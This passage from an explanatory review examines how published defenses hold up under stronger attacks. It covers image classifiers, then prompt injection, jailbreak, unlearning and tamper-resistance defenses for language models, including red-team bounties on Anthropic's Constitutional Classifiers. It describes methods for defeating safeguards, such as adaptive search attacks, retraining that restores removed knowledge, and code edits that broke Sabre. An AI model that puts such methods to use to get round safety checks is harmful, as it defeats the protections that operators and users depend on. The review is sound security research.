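where z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the attack using the new loss. Its designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack.

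AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 classifiers without a random component. The exception was a classifier whose designers had restarted their own attack 180 times, a far more expensive test than AutoAttack. They reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack found 52.84%. Sorting all 49 results by the size of the fall gives this distribution:

| Fall in robust accuracy | Number of classifiers |
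|---|---|
| None, or less than 1 point | 5 |
| 1 to 5 points | 23 |
| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| 10 to 20 points | 2 |
| 20 to 30 points | 3 |
| More than 30 points | 8 |

Accuracy fell by a median of 3.9 points and a mean of 10.6. Neither figure describes a typical case very well, because the classifiers form two clusters. The 36 classifiers that lost less than 10 points lost 3.3 on average. The other 13 lost an average of 31 points and account for more than three quarters of the total loss. Only three of the 49 lost between 7 and 23 points. Some papers contributed several classifiers, but the proportion is similar when counting papers, as 10 of 32 had at least one classifier that lost more than 10 points.

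Most of the small falls were in adversarial training and its close relatives. The large falls include many other methods, such as k-Winners-Take-All, which fell from 52.4% to 18.5%, and a defense for handwritten digits, which fell from 64.25% to zero. But five of the 13 large falls, including those of the two classifiers by Wang and Zhang, were in methods that their designers presented as improved forms of adversarial training. For all five, the cross-entropy attack alone gives an accuracy within four points of the published figure, while the attack using the new loss leaves at most 38%. These classifiers were good at resisting attacks that used one loss function, and their designers reported that as general robustness.

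Choosing the defense with the highest published accuracy would have been a bad strategy in 2020. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested at the 8/255 limit, four of the five with the highest reported accuracy were in the group with large falls. Sixteen of the 25 reported higher accuracy than the original adversarial training method, but seven of those turned out to be less robust than it. Two of the large falls came from papers that ICLR had rejected, so peer review caught some of the problem, but most of the rest had appeared at leading conferences.

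Defenses with a random component did worse. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six of these classifiers, and the median fall was 22.6 points. The original figures for some classifiers are estimates, because the designers published only graphs.

AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on a defense's accuracy under attack. When Croce and Hein gave one of the four attacks more attempts against k-Winners-Take-All, accuracy on a sample of 500 pictures dropped to 8.0%. The hand-built attack had already cut accuracy to 0.16% on another version of the defense. Some of the smaller falls in the table may therefore understate how far a stronger attack would lower accuracy. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, alongside attacks designed for that defense.

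### What held

Adversarial training is the one general method that survived all of this with its claims nearly intact. Madry and others put it in its standard form in a paper at the 2018 ICLR conference. Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε,

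where x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the alteration. At each training step, an attack (the inner maximum) looks for the worst alteration it can find, and the network (the outer minimum) then learns to label the altered picture correctly.

The 2018 attackers could not invalidate the claims for this defense, and they noted that Madry and others had already run all the checks for obfuscated gradients. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered the defense's measured accuracy under attack from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on handwritten digits.

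The claim held up, but it is modest. At 44.04% accuracy, an attacker who stays within the 8/255 limit gets a wrong label on more than half the photographs. The classifier also labels only 87% of unaltered photographs correctly, against about 95% for an ordinary one. Training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others. Later researchers made real progress. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and Hein's comparison was trained with extra data and reached 59.53%, 3 points below its published figure.

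Adversarial training was less robust when combined with thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All than on its own. If the attack used during training can't find the worst alterations, the network never learns to handle them. Adding a step that obscures gradients can therefore make a sound method less robust while raising its measured accuracy.

The other defenses that held up are *certified defenses*, which have a proven lower bound on their accuracy under attack. The proof has to cover every permitted alteration. One way to do this is to give the network a range for each pixel, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of a single value. The program works out the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could take, then repeats this for each later layer up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "7" is still above the highest possible score for every other digit, no permitted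 alteration can change the label. The calculated ranges are wider than necessary, so the method fails to certify some pictures that are safe, and the true robust accuracy can be higher than the proven bound.

A proof can give a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under attack, and an actual attack gives an upper bound. Croce and Hein tested a certified classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with changes to each pixel limited to 0.3 of the range from black to white. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. The reported figure was therefore too high even for this classifier, the most robust of the nine MNIST classifiers in the comparison. The proven lower bound was 93.32%, so later attacks can reduce the measured accuracy by at most another 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test pictures.

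Robustness has been harder to prove for more complicated images. Croce and Hein noted that certified defenses did not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were large, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* repeats the point in 2022. A certificate also covers only the kinds of changes it specifies. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and others as breaking certified defenses. If a proof is correct and the code implements it correctly, such an attack has to work outside the certified limit, for instance by making a larger change that people still overlook. This can be a serious practical problem even though the certified figure remains correct.

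### Catching a weak test in advance

Most defenses have no proof of robustness, so their designers need another way to tell whether an attack failed because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak. Pintor and others proposed checking a running attack for signs of failure, such as a vanished gradient. The *binarization test* in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* is more direct because it plants adversarial examples and checks whether the attack finds them.

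The tester takes a picture and makes many randomly altered copies of it, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly on its edge. The tester replaces the defended network's last layer with a new one trained to tell the inside copies from the edge copies, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the new classifier separates the two groups perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial example for the original picture, since it lies within the limit and gets a different label. The tester then runs the designers' original attack, and also tries random guessing to check that these examples aren't too easy to find.

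Zimmermann and his co-authors set the pass mark at 95% and applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses. Eleven failed, including those of two defenses that nobody had previously broken. For one of these, the defense with the faulty running statistics described earlier, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The other defense relied on a detector, which its designers' attack had ignored. A corrected attack cut the defense's robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%. These two failures are better evidence for the test than the other nine, which involved defenses already known to be broken.

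The two evaluations that wrongly passed show the test's limits. In one, the designers used a sound attack but pushed each picture away from the label the classifier had given it, even when that label was wrong, and so sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. More importantly, all thirteen defenses had flawed evaluations, so the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. Nine of the thirteen improved attacks passed the test, which is mildly reassuring.

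### Sabre

Nobody has to run such checks, and in 2024 reviewers at a leading security conference accepted Sabre, a defense with errors much like those of 2018. Its visibly impossible figures appear in the section above. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traces the errors. Sabre filters each input before classifying it. In one of the original results, on recordings of spoken commands, the classifier was more accurate under attack (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%).

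The cause was one line in the evaluation code that replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation. Athalye and his co-authors had invented this technique to attack defenses with unusable gradients, but Sabre's gradient was usable and worked much better than the approximation. After Carlini removed the line, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5% with the original 7 attack steps and to zero with 100.

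Sabre's designers then released three revised versions over about a month. The first added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini inserted one function call, which brought accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model to zero. On digits his attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but the defense still did worse than rounding alone, which attacks in 2017 had beaten 13% of the time. The second version used a different rounding step. Carlini disabled it during the attack by commenting out one line, and accuracy fell from about 90% to zero. The standard attack raised the third version's accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the attack by putting a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

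Two other faults had inflated the claim. Sabre's designers had not tried an adaptive attack, and they told Carlini that they meant Sabre to resist only the attacks in their paper. They had also tested ordinary adversarial training incorrectly. They reported about 30% accuracy on digits, when the correct figure is over 90%, which made Sabre look like a much larger advance than it could have been.

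Carlini worked on every one of these re-examinations except AutoAttack. Such heavy reliance on one person is less of a concern here than it would be in many fields, because anyone can run an altered picture through the classifier and see whether the label is wrong, and the attackers generally published their code. The main drawback is that a few experts can't attack every new defense, so many published figures have never been seriously tested.

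### Attacks by AI agents

AI agents could fill that gap, and *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they do it. Each agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures within the limit so that the classifier gets them wrong. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on unaltered pictures. The benchmark includes 51 implementations of defenses from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten published defenses to be as easy to analyze as possible.

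In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but far fewer of the 51 real defenses (the paper gives both 6 and 9). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the real defenses. By the time the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 had broken 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of several agents had broken 37% and 87%.

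Defenses that the agents failed to break may still be weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real implementations to run in the required form, and obtained a gradient from 22 of those. It got a one-step attack working 13 times, and usually went on to manage a full attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain. The successes also call for caution, because the benchmark's creators may have simplified some defenses or set them up poorly.

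Even so, the attempts cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defense, and these models are well over a year old. More recent work has moved from carrying out known attacks to designing new ones, mostly against language models. Defenses for those models have been failing in much the same way. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed jailbreak and prompt injection attacks that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods tested, although the attacks require access to the model's gradients.

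## Stronger attacks on research defenses for language models

Automatic attacks work less well on language models than on image classifiers, where a fixed set of four attacks lowered measured robustness in 48 of 49 cases. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and changing one word can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues describe the automatic attacks as slow and expensive, and skilled people routinely do better. Many designers have therefore tested their defenses with old lists of attacks, or with a generic attack given little computing time.

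### Twelve defenses

Nasr and co-authors, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, re-tested twelve defenses in October 2025. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the re-tests the rate was above 90% for most of the twelve defenses.

The defenses work in four ways. Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors, some of them company products, that screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker isn't meant to know about.

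For each defense, the team picked the attacks that seemed most likely to work. The four kinds were attacks that used gradients, attacks from a model trained by trial and error, attacks from a search program that kept revising its earlier attempts, and attacks by human volunteers. The team checked the attacks by hand because automatic scoring of attack success is unreliable.

The search program attacked eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents (language models that can use tools such as email). The agent does office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The program had up to 800 tries at each of 80 cases. The static figures in the table come from one stock attack that Nasr and his co-authors ran, except the 2% for MetaSecAlign, which its designers reported.

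| Defense | Model | Attack success, static | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
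| MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 76%, then 95% once the attacker knew the defense |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 2% | 96% |

The other four defenses did no better. The attack success rate reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and StruQ failed in every case tried. Data Sentinel's hidden check detected none of the attacks, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model.

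In the first row of the table, the stock attack succeeded on Gemini 30% of the time with no defense and 26% to 28% of the time with Spotlighting, PromptGuard or Model Armor. That is a difference of two or three cases out of 80, so these defenses did very little here even against an attack that wasn't adapted to them.

The stock attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a designer who tested a useless defense on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model, but in 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor. Those three defenses may have helped on that model. Nasr and his co-authors believe a bigger search budget would break them too, but they didn't test this.

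PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and his co-authors warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, since they followed each original paper's test and used different attacks. The 71% for PIGuard and the 100% for Circuit Breakers come from different tasks, so they don't show which defense is stronger. The study was meant to show that the usual evaluations mislead, which doesn't require comparable figures.

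### The human competition

The volunteers, more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes, beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them that a defense might be in place.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because it pools many people's attempts but counts only a single run of the program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

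MELON looks more effective when measured by the share of attack submissions that succeed. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON still fails if attackers can keep trying, but it might be useful to an operator who locks people out after a few suspicious messages. PromptGuard looked useless by the same measure, since in its one scenario submissions succeeded more often with the detector than without it on five of six models.

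### Eight defenses against prompt injection

Several months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had applied eight defenses to a small agent based on Vicuna-7B. They also applied six of the eight to a small agent based on Llama 3 8B, leaving out the two that didn't suit it. They tested on 100 cases drawn at random from a benchmark of 1,054. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against all fourteen combinations of defense and agent.

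Ordinary attacks already succeeded 56% of the time against the undefended Vicuna agent, so a success rate above 50% is not very surprising there. The results for the Llama agent are more informative because ordinary attacks succeeded only 9% of the time when it was undefended. For attacks that tried to make it do direct harm, such as sending money, the average success rate across defenses rose from 5% to 87%.

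Zhan and colleagues also separated the effect of adapting an attack to a defense from the effect of attacking harder. They compared attack text that a program had optimized against an undefended agent with text optimized against the particular defense. On Vicuna, a defense that filters out unnatural-looking text let through 24% of the text optimized against the undefended agent and 76% of the text optimized against the defense. For a defense that rewords incoming text, the figures on Llama were 8% and 54%.

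*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested defenses and found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. It averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defense. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 points. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time. The attackers saw only how the agent behaved, and they worked on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so the study doesn't show that the defenses are stronger than Nasr and his co-authors found.

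### Whether the re-tests changed the claim

Designers can fairly object that a re-test often gives the attacker more access and computing power than the original claim assumed, and so may refute a broader claim than anyone made. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, limits its claim to attacks chosen without reference to the defended model. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most setups the attack got no feedback to learn from, so they make no claim about adaptive attacks. A later adaptive attack that breaks this defense would therefore not refute the published claim.

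Nasr and his co-authors reply that security researchers have always assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They don't count a defense as secure if a rented cluster can beat it in a day. The broad claim is the one that matters to users, because real attackers aren't limited to the attacks in a benchmark.

The objection is weak for Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, Protect AI, PromptGuard and MELON, because people who didn't know these defenses were running beat all five. The objection also fails for Data Sentinel, because its designers had claimed that it resisted adaptive attacks. The computing argument is also weak, since the search program's successes on AgentDojo typically took 13 to 110 tries, depending on the defense and model.

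The original evaluation of Circuit Breakers included an attack with access to the model's internal signals, so the robustness claim covered that kind of access. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler modified this attack and reached 100% success on both released models.

The designers have a stronger case on other points. MetaSecAlign's 2% came from AgentDojo's static attacks, and Nasr and his co-authors got 5% when they ran the standard attack themselves, so the original number was about right but easy to misread. For MELON, the rise from 76% to 95% depends on knowledge that the designers assumed attackers wouldn't have. The attackers in Zhan and colleagues' study had full access to the model, the defense and its instructions, so those results provide little direct evidence about a commercial agent whose model outsiders can't inspect.

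### Knowledge that training was meant to remove

The same dispute comes up over *unlearning*, further training meant to erase a subject from a model so that no jailbreak can bring it out. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, re-tested RMU, then the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge. RMU had lowered one model's accuracy on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing scores 25%. The researchers' best method brought accuracy back to 64.7% and hardly changed the model's general knowledge.

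In one test, brief training on material unrelated to the hazardous topics brought the model's accuracy back to 61.6%. The model can hardly have learned dangerous biology from that material, so most of the knowledge must have remained after unlearning. A second unlearning method, NPO, resisted somewhat better, with accuracy returning to 52.7%, but both methods failed completely with more unrelated training.

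Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a cleaner test of whether knowledge is gone or hidden. They took facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. If the unlearning had worked, the retraining would be no help with those. They measured

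recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining),

with both accuracies taken on the remaining fifth. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, provided that the unlearning had not damaged the model's other abilities much. The ratio flatters the attacker slightly, because guessing earns marks too. On questions like those in the biology test, a model that had forgotten everything would still get about 25 / 64.4, or 39%. But 88% is a long way above that.

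Deeb and Roger also found that some earlier tests may overstate how well unlearning works. In these tests, researchers first teach a model made-up facts and then remove them. Facts added late in this way seem to be easier to remove than facts from the original training.

RMU's designers assumed an attacker who can only send the model questions, and they reported that further training undoes the protection. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they had more access than this, so most of their tests don't refute RMU's claim about outside users. The test that comes closest used an improved version of an automatic jailbreak that RMU had resisted in its designers' tests. The improved version raised accuracy to 53.9% through the prompt alone, although finding the prompts took more access than outside users have. If the claim is instead that RMU removes the knowledge from the model, looking inside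 the model is the right way to check, and Łucki and colleagues are right that the knowledge remains.

### Safeguards on models that anyone can modify

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and retrain it. A few researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR, which they said attackers could not remove even with hundreds of steps of further training. They tested it against 26 attack setups in biosecurity and reported that it was less reliable against some kinds of training.

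Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, and found the conclusions about both fragile. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), repeating the attack with different random seeds was enough to change the results, as was changing the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data. None of these changes gives the attacker a new kind of access, so the objection about changed threat models doesn't apply. *A Few Steps Further* extended the re-tests from two defenses to six and found, in the words of its title, that defenses "erode under continued training".

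Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these failures in *TamperBench*. They tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its score on a general exam. They rated the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, convincing help). Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack, including five whose designers had added defenses. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but it also cut exam accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

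Some of these defenses work against the weaker attacks their designers had in mind. Hossain and colleagues tuned one called Booster and limited the attacker to 64 training steps on data with only 2% harmful content. Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against a full-strength attack, all the configurations they tried in this experiment scored 0.82 or higher. The weaker attack may be a reasonable test for a company that lets customers retrain a model on its own servers and can limit what they do, and the designers' narrower claim has some value there.

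Resistance to a limited number of training steps is much less useful for a downloaded model, because the attacker decides how long to train. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues.

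Attackers can also skip retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and other safeguards against well-known attacks of this kind. This time the re-test went outside the stated threat model, since TAR's designers had said they were defending against retraining. The result is a fair warning to anyone planning to release a model's weights, but it doesn't refute TAR.

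### A guard model that partly held

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. Without a safeguard, their main attack on Vicuna-7B succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model, a second language model trained to judge requests and responses, cut this to 3%. Another safeguard lowered it to 65%, and the remaining five were indistinguishable from no defense.

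A different type of attack, using a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% before. The guard model still greatly reduced successful attacks and did better than most defenses in the 2025 re-tests, though the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. Alotaibi and Ahmed also address the threat-model issue, saying that their test is harder than any the safeguards originally faced and that the results are "not a correction of the original papers".

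Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards see the same prompt and let through shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two safeguards that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if their failures were unrelated, but 12% with a correlation of 0.5. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the full set of seven than Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated from testing each one separately. The full set also wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts.

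*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a small experiment by the designer of a set of prompt injection detectors. The 20 attacks targeted a single detector and reduced its catch rate from 100% to zero, but the combined set still caught all of them. Nasr and his co-authors targeted the whole system instead, and their attacks got past combined detectors too.

### Restricting what an agent can do

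The defenses that have held up best don't depend on the model behaving well. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, has the agent plan its actions from the user's request, before outside material can influence the plan. It labels each piece of data with its origin and who may receive it, and an ordinary program checks those labels against a set of rules before any tool runs. A planted instruction might still fool the model, but the program will block any action the rules forbid.

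CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections succeeded within its threat model, according to published results summarized in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Nasr and his co-authors, five of whom had also worked on CaMeL, left designs like it out of their study because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

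That makes later tests by other people important, but few exist. Narisetty and colleagues re-tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Its designers had reported that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. In three runs on a small open model, Narisetty and colleagues measured a fall from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

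This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The team used only one handwritten style of attack, which may have been weak, and tested eight user tasks from each of three simulated workplaces. In one workplace, attacks never succeeded even without a defense. The testers also build a product based on the same principle as Progent. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45% without it, and needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

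Ordinary code can also check a model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups, using an automatic attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. When a filter in the application's code checked each response before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Protecting a few embedded secrets is much narrower than stopping harmful actions in general, so the result doesn't carry over to agents with many tools.

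CaMeL's limits are better documented than those of most defenses, partly because its designers themselves demonstrated two ways to leak information past it. It doesn't try to stop a planted instruction from distorting a summary the user reads. It also works less well when the agent's next step depends on outside material, as when a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to a calendar. In such cases CaMeL asks the user to approve the action, and people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

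## Company claims about safeguards on released models

Anyone can download most research defenses and attack them for as long as they like. The safeguards on a commercial chatbot are harder to re-examine, because the company runs them on its own computers, can change them at any time and keeps some of the details secret. Most of the evidence comes from *red teaming*, in which people try to break a system with its owner's permission. Companies pay for red teaming through public challenges and bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Government institutes and competition organizers also conduct it.

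### Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best documented case. They are separate language models that screen a user's messages and the chatbot's replies and block anything they classify as dangerous. The first version targeted help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop *universal jailbreaks*, strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They argued that an untrained person would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so one leaked answer would be much less useful than a method that always works.

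Anthropic invited 405 people to a private bounty, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and cautiously reported it as "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions.

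Nine reports came fairly close, answering at least seven questions in half detail, although Sharma and colleagues thought that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied. No report answered more than five questions in full detail. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a partial jailbreak would also have revealed worrying gaps.

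One more report seemed to answer everything. Sharma and colleagues traced the answers to a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had triggered, and they didn't count the report because the classifier itself had worked. Excluding it is fair when judging the classifier, but an attacker would still have gotten the answers.

A bigger problem is that the evidence came from two different systems. The prototype that people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a chatbot nearly unusable. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. It was tested automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, and Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. As with the research defenses,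 a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how well a system resists attackers who adapt.

### The public challenge

On February 3, 2025, Anthropic put a model with safeguards online for a week and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days later it added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It counted 339 participants, all of whom had passed at least the first question, and about 3,700 hours of effort.

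The challenge result is compatible with the earlier one, because finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours doesn't rule out finding one in the next thousand or so. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Finding none in 3,000 hours therefore rules out rates above roughly one per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The challenge produced one or two in 3,700 hours, which is well below that limit. This calculation is rough, since attackers differ in skill and the two systems may have differed too.

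Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether their answers were good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. But participants had only seven days, a limit real attackers don't face.

In the announcement, Anthropic warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak" but predicted that the remaining ones would take far more effort to find. After the challenge, it made a weaker and more defensible claim than the paper's, concluding that the classifiers "can help mitigate these risks, especially if combined with other methods".

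### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports new bounties on the earlier design and three successors. A single attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got at least half the full detail on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
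|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads replies together with the questions | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The 27 hours can't be compared directly with the thousands of hours in the first bounty, because it is the average time that successful attackers reported spending, while the bounty total also includes time spent by everyone who failed.

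The results for the two-stage system depended on who tested it. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Like measured robust accuracy, a measured time to break a system is an upper bound, because a more skilled attacker might need less time.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, and the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This time the robustness and usability figures came from the same system, which refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was the lowest of the four, but that rate is based on one vulnerability. If the production system had been as weak as the two-stage system, testers would have expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 50% chance of finding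 one or none. If it had been as weak as the earlier design, they would have expected 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The production system is probably better than the earlier design, but this test can't show that it is better than the two-stage system.

In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

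On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling Mythos 5 over a jailbreak, according to the security company F5 (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 later ended. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four released models reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A regulator and a tester can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model if the regulator asks whether any jailbreak exists and the tester asks how much one costs.

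### Government tests across companies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 provides the broadest government evidence. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

AISI also measured *time-to-break*, the expert working time needed to find such a jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. This is good evidence that safeguards can greatly increase the work an attack requires. But the comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend.

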